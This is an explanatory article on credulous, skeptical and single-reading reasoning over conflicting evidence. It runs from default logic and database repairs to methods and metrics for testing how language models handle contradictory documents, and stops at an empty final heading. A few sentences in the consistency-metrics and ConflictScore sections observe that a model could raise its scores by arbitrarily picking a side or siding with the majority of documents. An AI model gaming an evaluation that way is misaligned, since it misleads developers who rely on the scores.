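# Credulous and Skeptical Stances of Language Models Toward Conflicting Evidence

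## What are the credulous and skeptical stances?

Credulous and skeptical reasoning are two ways to draw conclusions from contradictory information. A skeptical reasoner accepts only conclusions that hold in every consistent reading of the information, while a credulous reasoner accepts any conclusion that holds in at least one. Logicians worked out the distinction in the 1980s for programs that had to reason with rules of thumb and their exceptions, and argumentation theorists and database researchers later developed their own versions. The distinction also applies to language models, because users and search tools often give them documents that disagree.

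The names are slightly misleading. A skeptical reasoner still accepts a claim from a single document if no other evidence conflicts with it, and a credulous reasoner doesn't believe just any claim.

### A bridge with two opening years

Suppose that all the evidence about a certain bridge consists of three documents.

- Document A: the bridge is made of iron and opened in 1931.
- Document B: the bridge opened in 1934.
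- Document C: every bridge opened before 1940 is listed (the law protects it as a historic structure).

We also need the background knowledge, which no document states, that a bridge opens only once. Without it, the two years wouldn't conflict, since trains might have started crossing in 1931 and cars in 1934. With it, each year is a *contested claim*, one that some of the available evidence supports and some contradicts, while the claim about the iron is uncontested.

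Between them the documents make four claims: the bridge is iron, it opened in 1931, it opened in 1934, and bridges opened before 1940 are listed. These can't all be true. Throwing out the iron doesn't help, and neither does throwing out the listing rule, because the years still clash. Throwing out either one of the years does help, and then nothing else has to go. So there are two ways to keep as much as possible:

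- the 1931 reading: iron, opened in 1931, bridges opened before 1940 are listed;
- the 1934 reading: iron, opened in 1934, bridges opened before 1940 are listed.

A *reading* is a consistent selection of the sources' claims to which no further claim can be added without a contradiction. Logicians call it an extension, a repair or a maximal consistent subset, depending on the formalism. Iron plus the listing rule is consistent, but it isn't a reading, because a year can still be added.

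The two claims here contradict each other directly, but a conflict can involve more than two claims. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) gives an example with three facts: Victor is a teaching assistant for a course, the course is an undergraduate course, and Victor teaches it. Under the university's rules, the first two facts together make him a teaching assistant, the third makes him a lecturer, and nobody may be both. Any two of the facts are compatible, so a reader who compared them only in pairs would not find the conflict.

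The count of four claims also depends on how the statements are divided. Document A makes one statement, "iron and 1931", which the derivation above split into two claims. If it had been kept whole, the 1934 reading would have had to drop all of Document A, including the claim that the bridge is iron. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, warns against splitting statements just to get the answers one wants from the logic, which he calls "wishful formalization". He also sees some value in the practice, since it can save a sensible claim that shares a sentence with an impossible one. The split seems right for the bridge, because a mistake about the date is a poor reason to discard the claim about the material.

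### Three stances, seven questions

Write *K* for the set of claims that the sources make, and Cn(*R*) for everything that follows from a reading *R* of *K* together with the background knowledge. For any claim *φ*:

- The *skeptical stance* accepts *φ* if it follows on every reading: *φ* ∈ Cn(*R*) for all readings *R* of *K*.
- The *credulous stance*, also called brave, accepts *φ* if it follows on at least one reading: *φ* ∈ Cn(*R*) for some reading *R* of *K*.
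- The *single-reading stance* chooses one reading *R*\* and answers every question from it: *φ* ∈ Cn(*R*\*).

The table applies these to the bridge. Its last column shows a stricter kind of skepticism, which allows reasoning only from the claims that all readings share.

| Claim | Skeptical | Credulous | Single-reading (1931 chosen) | Single-reading (1934 chosen) | Shared claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
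| The bridge is made of iron | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| It opened in 1931 | – | accepts | accepts | – | – |
| It opened in 1934 | – | accepts | – | accepts | – |
| It opened in both years | – | – | – | – | – |
| It opened in 1931 or in 1934 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | – |
| It is listed | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | – |
| It charges a toll (no document mentions one) | – | – | – | – | – |

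A dash means that the reasoner doesn't accept the claim, which is weaker than denying it. In the skeptical column, "It opened in 1931" gets a dash, and so would "it did not open in 1931", because the readings disagree and the skeptical reasoner takes no view. "It opened in both years" also gets a dash, but its denial follows on every reading, so the right skeptical answer is no. The question of the toll stays open for lack of evidence, rather than because of conflicting evidence as with the year, since no reading supports the claim or rules it out.

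The credulous reasoner has the opposite problem, because it accepts both "it opened in 1931" from one reading and "it did not open in 1931" from the other.

Many authors also call the single-reading stance "credulous". Horty lists two credulous options: picking an arbitrary reading, and accepting whatever some reading supports. They give different answers when someone asks about both years, since a reasoner who picks one reading and says yes to 1931 will say no to 1934, while one who accepts whatever some reading supports will say yes to both. Horty thinks picking a reading is a sensible policy, or at least a common one, because people often settle into one coherent point of view while knowing that others exist. But he objects that it doesn't define a set of conclusions, since two reasoners, or the same reasoner on different days, could pick different readings.

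### Why "listed" floats

The bridge is listed on every reading. On the 1931 reading, it is listed because it opened in 1931, and on the 1934 reading, because it opened in 1934. Both years are before 1940, but at most one of these reasons can be sound. A claim that follows on every reading, but for different and incompatible reasons, is a *floating conclusion*, a term Horty credits to Makinson and Schlechta's *Floating Conclusions and Zombie Paths* (1991). "It opened in 1931 or in 1934" is also a floating conclusion. "Iron" is not, because it rests on the same half of Document A whichever year is right.

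The stricter rule in the table's last column removes every claim the readings disagree about before any conclusions are drawn. The two readings share only the listing rule and the claim that the bridge is iron, so that claim still follows. "Listed" doesn't, because the listing rule applies to bridges opened before 1940 and the shared claims include no opening date. For the same reason, it doesn't follow that the bridge opened in one of the two years.

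In symbols, the two kinds of skepticism differ only in the order of two operations:

- ordinary skepticism: *φ* ∈ ⋂ Cn(*R*), which draws the conclusions of each reading and then keeps the common ones;
- shared claims only: *φ* ∈ Cn(⋂ *R*), which keeps the common claims and then draws conclusions.

Ho and Schlobach call an answer "possible" if some reading supports it, "plausible" if all readings support it, and one of the "surest" if it follows from the part the readings share. Every surest answer is plausible and every plausible answer is possible, so the standards in the bridge table get more permissive from the shared claims to the skeptical stance to the credulous one. Most of the literature treats ordinary skepticism, which accepts floating conclusions, as the correct kind, but Horty disputes this because two sources that undermine each other may both be wrong.

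### Accepting each year without accepting both

The credulous row for "both years" is correct, though it can look like a slip. A credulous reasoner accepts the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 and, separately, the claim that it opened in 1934. It doesn't accept that the bridge opened in both years, because the definition requires one reading that supports the whole claim, and no reading contains both dates. Credulous conclusions therefore don't obey the ordinary rule that accepted claims can be joined with "and". Horty calls the resulting set of conclusions "peculiar" for this reason.

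A credulous reasoner does not accept all the claims at once. If a reasoner pooled all four claims with the background knowledge and applied classical logic, it would conclude that the bridge opened in 1931 and also, from the 1934 date, that it did not. The first conclusion implies that the bridge opened in 1931 or charges a toll. Since the second rules out a 1931 opening, it would follow that the bridge charges a toll. The same steps would prove any other claim. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (Haak, Koopmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that an inconsistent body of knowledge entails every fact, which makes ordinary inference useless. A credulous reasoner avoids this by keeping the readings separate. Each reading is consistent on its own, and none implies that the bridge charges a toll.

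Instead of concluding "it opened in 1931", the credulous reasoner could conclude "there is good reason to believe that it opened in 1931", and likewise for 1934. Those two statements are consistent. Horty grants that this variant yields useful information but points out that it sidesteps the question. Someone who needs a date for a plaque would learn that there are two good candidates, but not which one to use.

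### A source's claims and a reading's conclusions

Paraphrasing the credulous stance as "accept it if some source says it" is wrong in general, although it gives the right result for the years.

No document says that the bridge is listed. Document C doesn't mention this bridge, and Documents A and B don't mention listing. The conclusion requires combining C with a date from A or B. So a reasoner who searched each document separately for a sentence that supports "listed" would find none, although the claim follows on every reading and even the skeptical reasoner accepts it.

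The paraphrase also fails in the other direction. Imagine a fourth document, which states that the bridge opened in 1931 and opened again in 1934. Now a source does assert that the bridge opened in both years, but that assertion contradicts the background knowledge by itself, so it belongs to no reading and a credulous reasoner still doesn't accept it. (This assumes that the assertion goes in whole. Cut in half, it would merely add a second vote for each year.)

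The definitions don't depend on how many sources back a claim or how reliable they are. If ten documents gave 1931 and one gave 1934, the readings would still disagree about the year, and the skeptical answer would still be that the year is open. A reasoner who wants to consider the number or reliability of sources has to do so separately, for instance by choosing the better-supported reading and answering from that.

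### Default logic and the Nixon diamond

The idea of several acceptable readings comes from work on *nonmonotonic* reasoning, in which new information can make a reasoner withdraw an earlier conclusion. In classical logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. But people often withdraw conclusions in everyday reasoning. For example, they assume that Polly flies when they hear that Polly is a bird, and take it back when they learn that Polly is a penguin.

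The computer scientist Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980) presents a logic for such assumptions. A theory in this logic consists of hard facts and default rules. A default rule allows someone who believes *α* to also believe *γ*, as long as *β* is consistent with everything they believe. In the bird example, *α* is "Polly is a bird", while *β* and *γ* are both "Polly flies". Applying the rules until they add no new beliefs produces an *extension*, which *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) describes as an acceptable set of beliefs about the world. When rules conflict, there can be several extensions.

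The standard example is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A reasoner who applies the Quaker rule first concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, and the Republican rule then no longer applies because its conclusion would contradict that belief. Applying the Republican rule first has the reverse effect. This gives two extensions. Both contain the facts that Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican, but one says he was a pacifist and the other says he was not. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about his pacifism, while a credulous one accepts "pacifist" and accepts "not a pacifist", but not their conjunction.

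The bridge example has this structure if we treat it as a hard fact that a document makes a claim, and as a default rule that the claim is true. The two extensions then match the two readings.

Reiter and Criscuolo wanted to make no assumption about whether John, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. They rewrote the rules so that the Quaker rule applies only to people not known to be Republicans, and the Republican rule only to people not known to be Quakers. This produces skepticism about John without a general policy for comparing extensions. Reiter himself seems to have been less skeptical. According to Horty, Reiter's 1980 article considers Mary, who works in Vancouver and whose spouse lives in Toronto, with defaults that people live where they work and that they live where their spouses live. Reiter seems to favor simply choosing one of the two cities. The more cautious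 conclusion, that she lives in one or the other, appears in a footnote.

*A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987), a paper about networks of categories that inherit properties from one another, introduced the words "credulous" and "skeptical" to this field. An older pair of terms, "brave" and "cautious", marks the same distinction. Their skeptic refuses to draw conclusions in ambiguous situations, and they compare it to the ancient skeptics, who withheld judgment wherever they could find a reason for the opposite view. But it isn't always skeptical in the sense defined above. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, that football fans typically are not, and that Nixon was also a football fan. Their skeptic has no view on whether Nixon is a pacifist, so it drops the argument that he is anti-military because he is a pacifist. Nothing then opposes the football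 rule, so it concludes that Nixon is not anti-military, even though there is an extension in which he is.

### Arguments that attack each other

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) presents the best-known general framework for such disputes. The framework represents a dispute only as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, ignoring what they are about. A set of arguments defends a member if it attacks everything that attacks that member. The set is admissible if no argument in it attacks another and it defends all its members. An admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set is a *preferred extension*, which corresponds to a reading.

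In the Nixon diamond, the arguments "pacifist because Quaker" and "not a pacifist because Republican" attack each other. Each defends itself by attacking the other, so each forms a preferred extension by itself. The dates in Documents A and B conflict in the same way. Dung showed that default logic and several other formalisms are special cases of this scheme, which is why its vocabulary is so widely used.

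Dung defines "skeptical" differently, by the *grounded extension*. One builds it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever those defend, and repeating until there is nothing new to add. In the Nixon diamond every argument is attacked, so the grounded extension is empty. That agrees with skepticism as defined above, but Dung notes that in general the grounded extension can differ from the common part of the preferred extensions. Suppose *w* and *x* attack each other, both attack *y*, and *y* attacks *z*. The preferred extensions are {*w*, *z*} and {*x*, *z*}, so *z* belongs to both, because *w* and *x* each defend it by attacking *y*. The grounded extension is still empty. Like "listed", *z* has a defender on every reading but never the same one, and Dung's grounded skeptic leaves it out.

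### Repairing a database

Database researchers met the problem in a more practical form. A large collection of records contains errors, the errors contradict one another or break the rules that the data should obey, and people want to query it anyway, before anyone has worked out which records are wrong. The answer is to define a *repair* as a largest subset of the records that is consistent with the rules, and to state what a query returns in terms of repairs. Haak and colleagues give the definitions in the notation of description logics, a family of languages for stating facts about individuals and general rules about categories. With *T* for the rules, and ⊨ for "entails":

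- *Brave* semantics accepts *φ* if ⟨*T*, *R*⟩ ⊨ *φ* for some repair *R*.
- *AR* semantics accepts *φ* if ⟨*T*, *R*⟩ ⊨ *φ* for every repair *R*.

Brave is the credulous stance and AR (short for "ABox repair") is the skeptical one. An ABox is the part of the data that holds facts about individuals. A third variant, *IAR*, intersects the repairs before drawing any conclusions, so it is the same as the shared-claims-only rule.

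Their medical example has the same structure as the bridge example. A glucose monitor shows that a patient's blood sugar is high, and a finger-stick test shows that it is low. Either condition counts as a glycemic crisis. "High", "low" and "glycemic crisis" all follow under brave semantics, but only "glycemic crisis" follows under AR semantics. The crisis is a floating conclusion, and it seems worth accepting here, at least if we can rule out that both devices are wrong and the patient's blood sugar is normal.

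The two semantics can also differ in how much computation they require. One supporting repair is enough to establish a brave answer, while an AR answer must hold in every repair. If documents disagreed about ten independent facts, with two candidate values for each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 repairs. Haak and colleagues report that for DL-Lite, a group of deliberately simple description logics, checking a brave answer is computationally easy, but checking an AR answer is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. In EL⊥, another widely used description logic, brave answers are also hard to check.

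### Where language models meet conflicting evidence

When a language model answers a question, it can draw on both its *parametric memory* and the text in its prompt. Parametric memory is what the model learned in training, and is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search step finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use information that is private, newer than its training, or too obscure for it to have learned. But it also regularly receives documents that nobody has checked against each other.

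A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement within this material. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) sorts these conflicts into three kinds according to where the two sides come from.

An *inter-context* conflict is one between supplied documents. A prompt that contains Documents A and B has one.

In a *context–memory* conflict, a document in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. Wallat and colleagues give the example of the baseball player Juan Soto. A model whose training data end in 2024 has learned that he plays for the San Diego Padres, but the prompt contains an article reporting that he joined the New York Mets in 2025. The bridge case would be a context–memory conflict if the prompt contained Document A and the model had learned the 1934 date in training.

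An *intra-memory* conflict lies within parametric memory. If the training data gave both years for the bridge, a model might answer 1931 to one phrasing of the question and 1934 to another, even with no document in the prompt.

The definitions of the stances cover all three kinds of conflict because they apply to any claim, whether it came from a document or from training. But they require a fixed list of what counts as evidence. Suppose a prompt contains Documents A and C, and the model learned the year 1934 in training. If what it learned counts as a source, there are two readings, and a skeptical reasoner leaves the year open. If the user has told the model to answer only from the documents, there is one reading, and the answer is 1931 on all three stances.

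## How can a set of questions reveal a model's stance?

Suppose a language model receives the three documents about the bridge, plus the background fact that a bridge opens only once, and a user asks whether the bridge opened in 1931. Either answer would leave the model's stance unclear. A "no" fits equally well with a skeptical model, which doesn't accept contested claims, and with a model that has settled on the 1934 reading and answers every question on that basis. A "yes" could come from a credulous model or from one that has settled on 1931.

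Asking about 1934 as well distinguishes these cases. The credulous model answers yes again, each single-reading model answers yes for exactly one year, and the skeptical model answers yes for neither. Finding a model's stance therefore requires a *query set*, a group of related questions about the same evidence whose answers the tester scores together.

### Building a query set

No published study seems to sort language models into credulous, skeptical and single-reading patterns. The procedure below applies the definitions and is not an established benchmark.

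1. Work out the readings of the evidence, and pair each contested claim with a rival that can't be true alongside it.
2. For each question, start a fresh conversation that contains the documents, the background knowledge and that question alone.
3. Allow three answers: "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".
4. Besides the contested claims, ask about their conjunction (did it open in both years?), their disjunction (did it open in 1931 or in 1934?) and a floating conclusion (is it listed?). Add a claim that no source disputes and one that no source mentions.
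5. Compare the answers with the pattern that each stance predicts.

In the table, "?" stands for "cannot be determined". The last two columns are not stances, but a tester has to rule them out.

| Question | Skeptical | Shared claims only | Credulous | Single-reading (1931) | Overlooks the conflict | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931? | ? | ? | yes | yes | yes | no |
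| Opened in 1934? | ? | ? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Opened in both years? | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Opened in 1931 or in 1934? | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Listed? | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Made of iron? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Charges a toll? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | no |

(A credulous reasoner accepts both that the bridge opened in 1931 and that it didn't. The table puts "yes" wherever the reasoner accepts the claim in the question.)

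The set includes a question about both years because a model can accept each year without being credulous. It may not have noticed that the dates conflict, in which case it has no reason to deny that the bridge opened twice. Models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed in this way. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes a test with 380 sets of contradictory statements about where objects lie on a fictional map. The models could either infer how two of the objects were related or point out the inconsistency. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged it in 15% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, while o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, flagged it in 99%. It also makes sense to ask about the contradiction directly, but in a separate conversation, since the question would alert the model.

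Separate conversations matter for the other questions as well. If a model has just answered yes to 1931, that answer is part of its prompt for the next question, and the model may answer no to 1934 only to stay consistent with it. A credulous model would then look like a single-reading one.

The third answer needs a definition. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark for models with downloadable weights, counts "Indeterminate" as correct when a problem's premises contradict one another, but its prompt never tells the model to use the label that way. As the paper acknowledges, a wrong answer may therefore come from a different understanding of the label. Telling a model to answer "cannot be determined" whenever documents disagree would be telling it to be skeptical, so its answers would reveal little about what it would have done otherwise. A more neutral definition is "use this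 if the documents do not settle the question", which lets the model decide whether a disagreement leaves a question unsettled. The toll question then shows whether the model uses the label at all.

Logic benchmarks already contain some of these question types. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the Nixon diamond, which has a contested claim. It also includes an extended version in which both sides of the dispute lead to the same floating conclusion, that Nixon was politically active.

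### Both, one or neither

For each contested pair, a model accepts both claims, exactly one, or neither. Let *b*, *o* and *n* be the shares of pairs in these three groups, so that *b* + *o* + *n* = 1. A perfectly credulous model has *b* = 1, a perfectly single-reading model has *o* = 1, and a perfectly skeptical model has *n* = 1.

Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 pairs:

| | Both accepted | Exactly one accepted | Neither accepted | Single claims accepted |
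|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Model 2 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 110 of 200 (55%) |

Model 2 accepts exactly one claim in nearly every pair, while Model 1 does so in only half, but scoring the 200 claims one at a time would show no difference between the models. If a model accepts both claims in a fraction *b* of pairs, exactly one in *o*, and neither in *n*, its overall acceptance rate is *a* = *b* + *o*/2. Substituting *o* = 1 − *b* − *n* gives *a* = (1 + *b* − *n*)/2, so the rate depends only on the difference between *b* and *n*. That difference is 10 points for both models, so both accept 55% of the claims. A model that accepted both claims in 55 pairs and neither in the other 45 would have the same rate without ever choosing between conflicting claims.

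Model 1 accepts both claims in 30% of pairs, exactly one in 50%, and neither in 20%. A model that ignored the documents and accepted each claim at random with a probability of 0.55 would produce about the same results (0.55² ≈ 30%, 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 50%, and 0.45² ≈ 20%). On this evidence, Model 1 may have no stance at all, even though its answers look credulous on some pairs and skeptical on others.

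Horty objects to the single-reading stance because the same reasoner could pick different readings on different days. A model could pick a different reading in each new conversation, which causes a similar problem. If it picks one of two readings at random each time, it will accept both claims in a quarter of pairs and neither in another quarter, even though it answers from a single reading in each conversation.

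Repeating every question, perhaps twenty times, helps distinguish a consistent stance from changing readings of the evidence. A model that is credulous about a pair will accept both claims almost every time, and a skeptical one will almost never accept either. A model that keeps changing its reading will accept each claim some of the time and otherwise say "no", whereas a skeptical model will say "cannot be determined". It therefore helps to split the "neither" group by which of these two answers the model gave. Asking about both years in one conversation also helps distinguish changing readings from guessing, but the first answer can influence the second.

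Repetition does not make up for a small number of pairs. With 100 pairs, a "both" rate of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 9 points.

The three rates also work only if each conflict is between two claims. In the example of Victor, the teaching assistant, three facts clash although any two are compatible, and each reading keeps two of the three. A single-reading model would accept both members of some pair and look credulous. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* that larger sets of claims can also be inconsistent even when every pair is compatible. The remedy is to find the smallest group of claims that can't all be true and count how many of them the model accepts. In Victor's case, a credulous model would accept all three, a single-reading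 model two and a skeptical model none.

The most similar published method to the three rates comes from work on using language models inside logic programs. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) ask a model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it, so a statement can be verified only, refuted only, both or neither. But their aim is to reason safely with what the model learned in training, despite its gaps and contradictions, rather than with evidence from a set of documents.

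### Why consistency scores favor picking a side

Several metrics compare a model's answers across questions. One of them, *negation consistency*, requires a model to accept either a claim or its negation, but not both. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a violation by an older model, Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

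Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, add rules for "and" and "or". A model should accept "*p* and *q*" exactly when it accepts both parts, and "*p* or *q*" exactly when it accepts at least one. They allow models to answer only yes or no, and they negate a fact by replacing its object with a rival one, as one might replace 1931 with 1934. On contested pairs, their negation score would therefore be the "exactly one accepted" rate.

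These rules make sense for fact-checking, where each claim is true or false and the model is supposed to know which. When documents conflict, the rules favor a reasoner that commits to a single reading. A skeptic limited to yes or no will say no to 1931, no to 1934 and yes to "1931 or 1934", which breaks the rules for negation and "or". A credulous reasoner says yes to each year and no to both together, which breaks the rules for negation and "and". Only the single-reading reasoner obeys all three rules, so a model could raise its score by arbitrarily taking a side in every dispute.

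Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, score larger groups of questions and do allow "unknown". Their benchmark has 390 case files, each a set of premises about something like a meeting schedule or a company's access rules, with groups of about five related statements to judge. The model labels each statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown. "Entailed" commits it to the statement, "contradicted" commits it to the statement's negation, and "unknown" commits it to nothing. A solver, which is a program that checks whether logical formulas can all be true together, then tests the commitments against the premises. This yields three metrics:

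- *Case Satisfiability Rate* is the share of question groups in which all the commitments are compatible with the premises and with one another.
- *Contradiction Density* is the share of answers that turn a consistent set of commitments into an inconsistent one.
- *Revision Cost* is the average number of commitments that a model would have to change to become consistent again.

A model can label most statements correctly and still give inconsistent answers across a group of questions. DeepSeek-R1 labeled 80% of statements correctly when it answered directly, but its answers were consistent in only 56% of question groups. The other four models in the main comparison were consistent in between 46% and 55% of groups. Taking a majority vote over 20 answers to each question raised consistency by only about seven points, since the vote on each question doesn't take the other questions into account.

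Salla and colleagues then had the solver check for contradictions after every answer. When the solver found one, it identified the conflicting commitments, and the model got up to two attempts to revise them. This raised the Case Satisfiability Rate to 88–94% and lowered Revision Cost from 1.9–2.6 to 0.3–0.7. They report Contradiction Density only for the repaired system, where it ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 depending on the type of case. In a second comparison, DeepSeek-R1's starting rate is 62% and its accuracy is 68%, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but both comparisons show a large improvement.

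The premises in these case files don't conflict, so every contradiction comes from the model. The bridge documents contradict each other, so no answers could be compatible with all of them. To use the metrics there, one would have to check the answers against the background knowledge alone. A credulous model would fail by accepting two opening years, with a Revision Cost of one, because giving up either year would remove the contradiction. The skeptical and single-reading models would pass, and so would a model that answered "unknown" to everything. To catch that last case, Salla and colleagues report how often models answered "unknown". The share stayed between 16% and 19% when they added the solver.

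### Scoring a written answer

Many answers from language models are paragraphs, and a grader has to find the claims in them before it can score anything. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, do this in three stages. A language model first splits the answer into small factual claims. It then compares each claim with each document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Finally, two formulas combine the labels. For an answer with *m* claims, let *D*⁺ be the set of documents that support a given claim and *D*⁻ the set that contradict it:

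- CS-C = (number of claims for which neither *D*⁺ nor *D*⁻ is empty) / *m*
- CS-R = the average over all claims of |*D*⁻| / (|*D*⁺| + |*D*⁻|)

CS-C is the share of claims in the answer that are contested, and CS-R measures how much of the relevant evidence opposes them. Lower is better for both. In the paper's example, an answer contains six claims, each with at least one supporting document, but four of them also have a document against them, so CS-C is 4/6, or 0.67. CS-R is 0.38.

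Suppose a model writes that the bridge is iron and opened in 1931. No document disputes that the bridge is iron, so that claim adds nothing to either score. One document supports the date and one disputes it, so CS-C is 1/2 and CS-R is the average of 0 and 1/2, or 1/4.

FactScore, a widely used metric from 2023, also splits an answer into claims, but it treats the documents as a single body of evidence. As Liu and colleagues point out, it accepts a claim if any document supports it, even if another document contradicts it. It would therefore give the six-claim answer a perfect score of 1.0.

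A grader that works this way is itself credulous. If a document doesn't contradict itself or the background knowledge, each of its claims belongs to at least one reading, because one can start from the document's claims and keep adding others until no more fit. A credulous reasoner would therefore accept any claim that FactScore passes on the basis of such a document. It would also accept that the bridge is listed, which FactScore wouldn't pass because no single document says so. An answer that gave 1931 as the opening year in its first paragraph and 1934 in its last would lose no points. A developer who used such a grader to choose between models couldn't tell that one of them was credulous.

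ConflictScore penalizes that answer, but it would give the same CS-C to one that stated only 1931. It can separate models that assert contested claims from models that don't, but telling credulous models from single-reading ones would also require checking whether the same answer contains rival claims. CS-R also depends on the number of documents on each side. A claim with nine documents for it and one against contributes 0.1, and its rival contributes 0.9, so a model can lower its CS-R by siding with the majority. None of the stances as defined depends on the number of documents on each side.

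*Disclosure*, telling the user that the sources disagree, is meant to lower the score. Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim if it supports part of it, so both documents support "sources give either 1931 or 1934" and neither opposes it. But if the answer says that Document A reports 1931 and Document B reports 1934, the first stage may split this into two claims, each of which then counts as taking a side. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which seems serious because attributing each claim to its source is often the clearest form of disclosure. Labeling documents one at a time also misses conclusions that follow only from combining two of them. For "listed", all three bridge documents might count as irrelevant, although the claim follows on every reading.

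Liu and colleagues tested the labeling stage on ConflictBench, which they assembled from five existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 items has a claim and some documents, and 1,280 items contain a conflict. Using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method classified 93.5% of the items correctly. It found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. Its true accuracy may be higher, because Liu and colleagues examined 50 of its errors by hand and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the datasets.

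However, some conflicts in the benchmark are not contradictions. One question is about the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, and the documents give figures from different dates, all of which could be correct. Another is about whether infinite scrolling is good web design. A set of questions meant to reveal stances needs claims that cannot both be true, like the two years in the opening example.

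### Biases that imitate a stance

A model that tends to answer "no" will accept few contested claims and look skeptical. If a model would accept exactly one reading in each of 100 pairs, but a bias turns a fifth of its "yes" answers into "no", 20 pairs will move from "exactly one" to "neither". A bias toward "yes" makes a model look credulous in the same way.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. He gave five models binary questions about legal texts, first with two neutral options, such as "valid" and "void", and then in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form produced 31% to 203% more answers on the "no" side, depending on the model. "No" also became more common in four of the five models when they were asked whether they disagreed with a statement, where "no" meant agreement,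 so the shift wasn't a tendency to disagree. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

Other tests also show that such biases are common, but their direction varies. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate bias toward "no" in every model it covers, whereas *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds some models strongly biased toward "yes" and others toward "no". *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2024) uses "skeptic" for models that too often call a statement false even though the text they are given supports it. A skeptic in the sense of the three stances would accept that statement.

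A model that answers "yes" may be drawn to the word itself, to the first option listed, or to the affirmative verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects by putting 1.35 million questions about moral dilemmas to ten frontier models. The questions asked whether the model approved of an action or whether it opposed it, listed "yes" first or "no" first, and in some versions replaced both words with the letters A and B. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a pull of 0.70 toward the word "no" and a further 0.21 toward whichever option came last. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the yes/no version, but with neutral letters and every order balanced, it still had a pull of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. On contested pairs, a pull like that would look like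 credulity, though the sizes measured on moral dilemmas may not carry over to questions about documents.

One control is to vary the wording, the order and the labels, and average the results. Another is to remove the options. Huang also let models state their decisions in their own words and had a second model classify them, with a separate category for answers that committed to neither side. For the bridge, the second model would record "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". Classifiers from two developers agreed in 99.3% of cases.

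Reversing the question, which is the usual check for bias, doesn't work well for contested claims. In Huang's test, a model that answers yes to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" contradicts itself. But a credulous reasoner should answer yes to both "did it open in 1931?" and "did it open in some other year?", so those answers could come from a bias or a stance. The toll question is more useful because no stance justifies accepting a claim that no document mentions. If a model often answers yes to such claims, bias probably contributes to its high "both" rate.

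Easy questions like the one about iron can't replace this check. Huang found that the biases nearly vanish where a model has a firm view and are largest where it is close to undecided. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) likewise found in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* that, on factual questions, the bias toward "no" was strongest where models lacked the relevant knowledge.

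### Formats without a skeptical answer

"Did the bridge open in 1931 or 1934? Choose one" makes every obedient model look single-reading. A plain yes/no question is less restrictive, but it merges "no" with "I can't tell", so a skeptic has to give the same answer as someone who believes the claim is false. Hence the third option in the procedure. (*Abstention*, declining to give a definite answer, is the response that these formats exclude.)

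A drawback of the third option is that some models choose it even when they can answer correctly. In the 2025 study, Song and colleagues added "Unanswerable" to yes/no questions that each model had already shown it could answer. The small model Qwen2.5-7B then switched from a correct "no" to the new option about 60% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. For correct "yes" answers, the rates were 9% and 3%. A model like Qwen2.5-7B would look skeptical about the bridge's opening year whether or not the documents disagreed. To detect this, a tester can include uncontested claims, some true and some false according to the documents, and measure how often the model answers "cannot be determined" to those. Running all the queries with and without the option shows how much of the apparent skepticism depends on it.

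### What the model already knew

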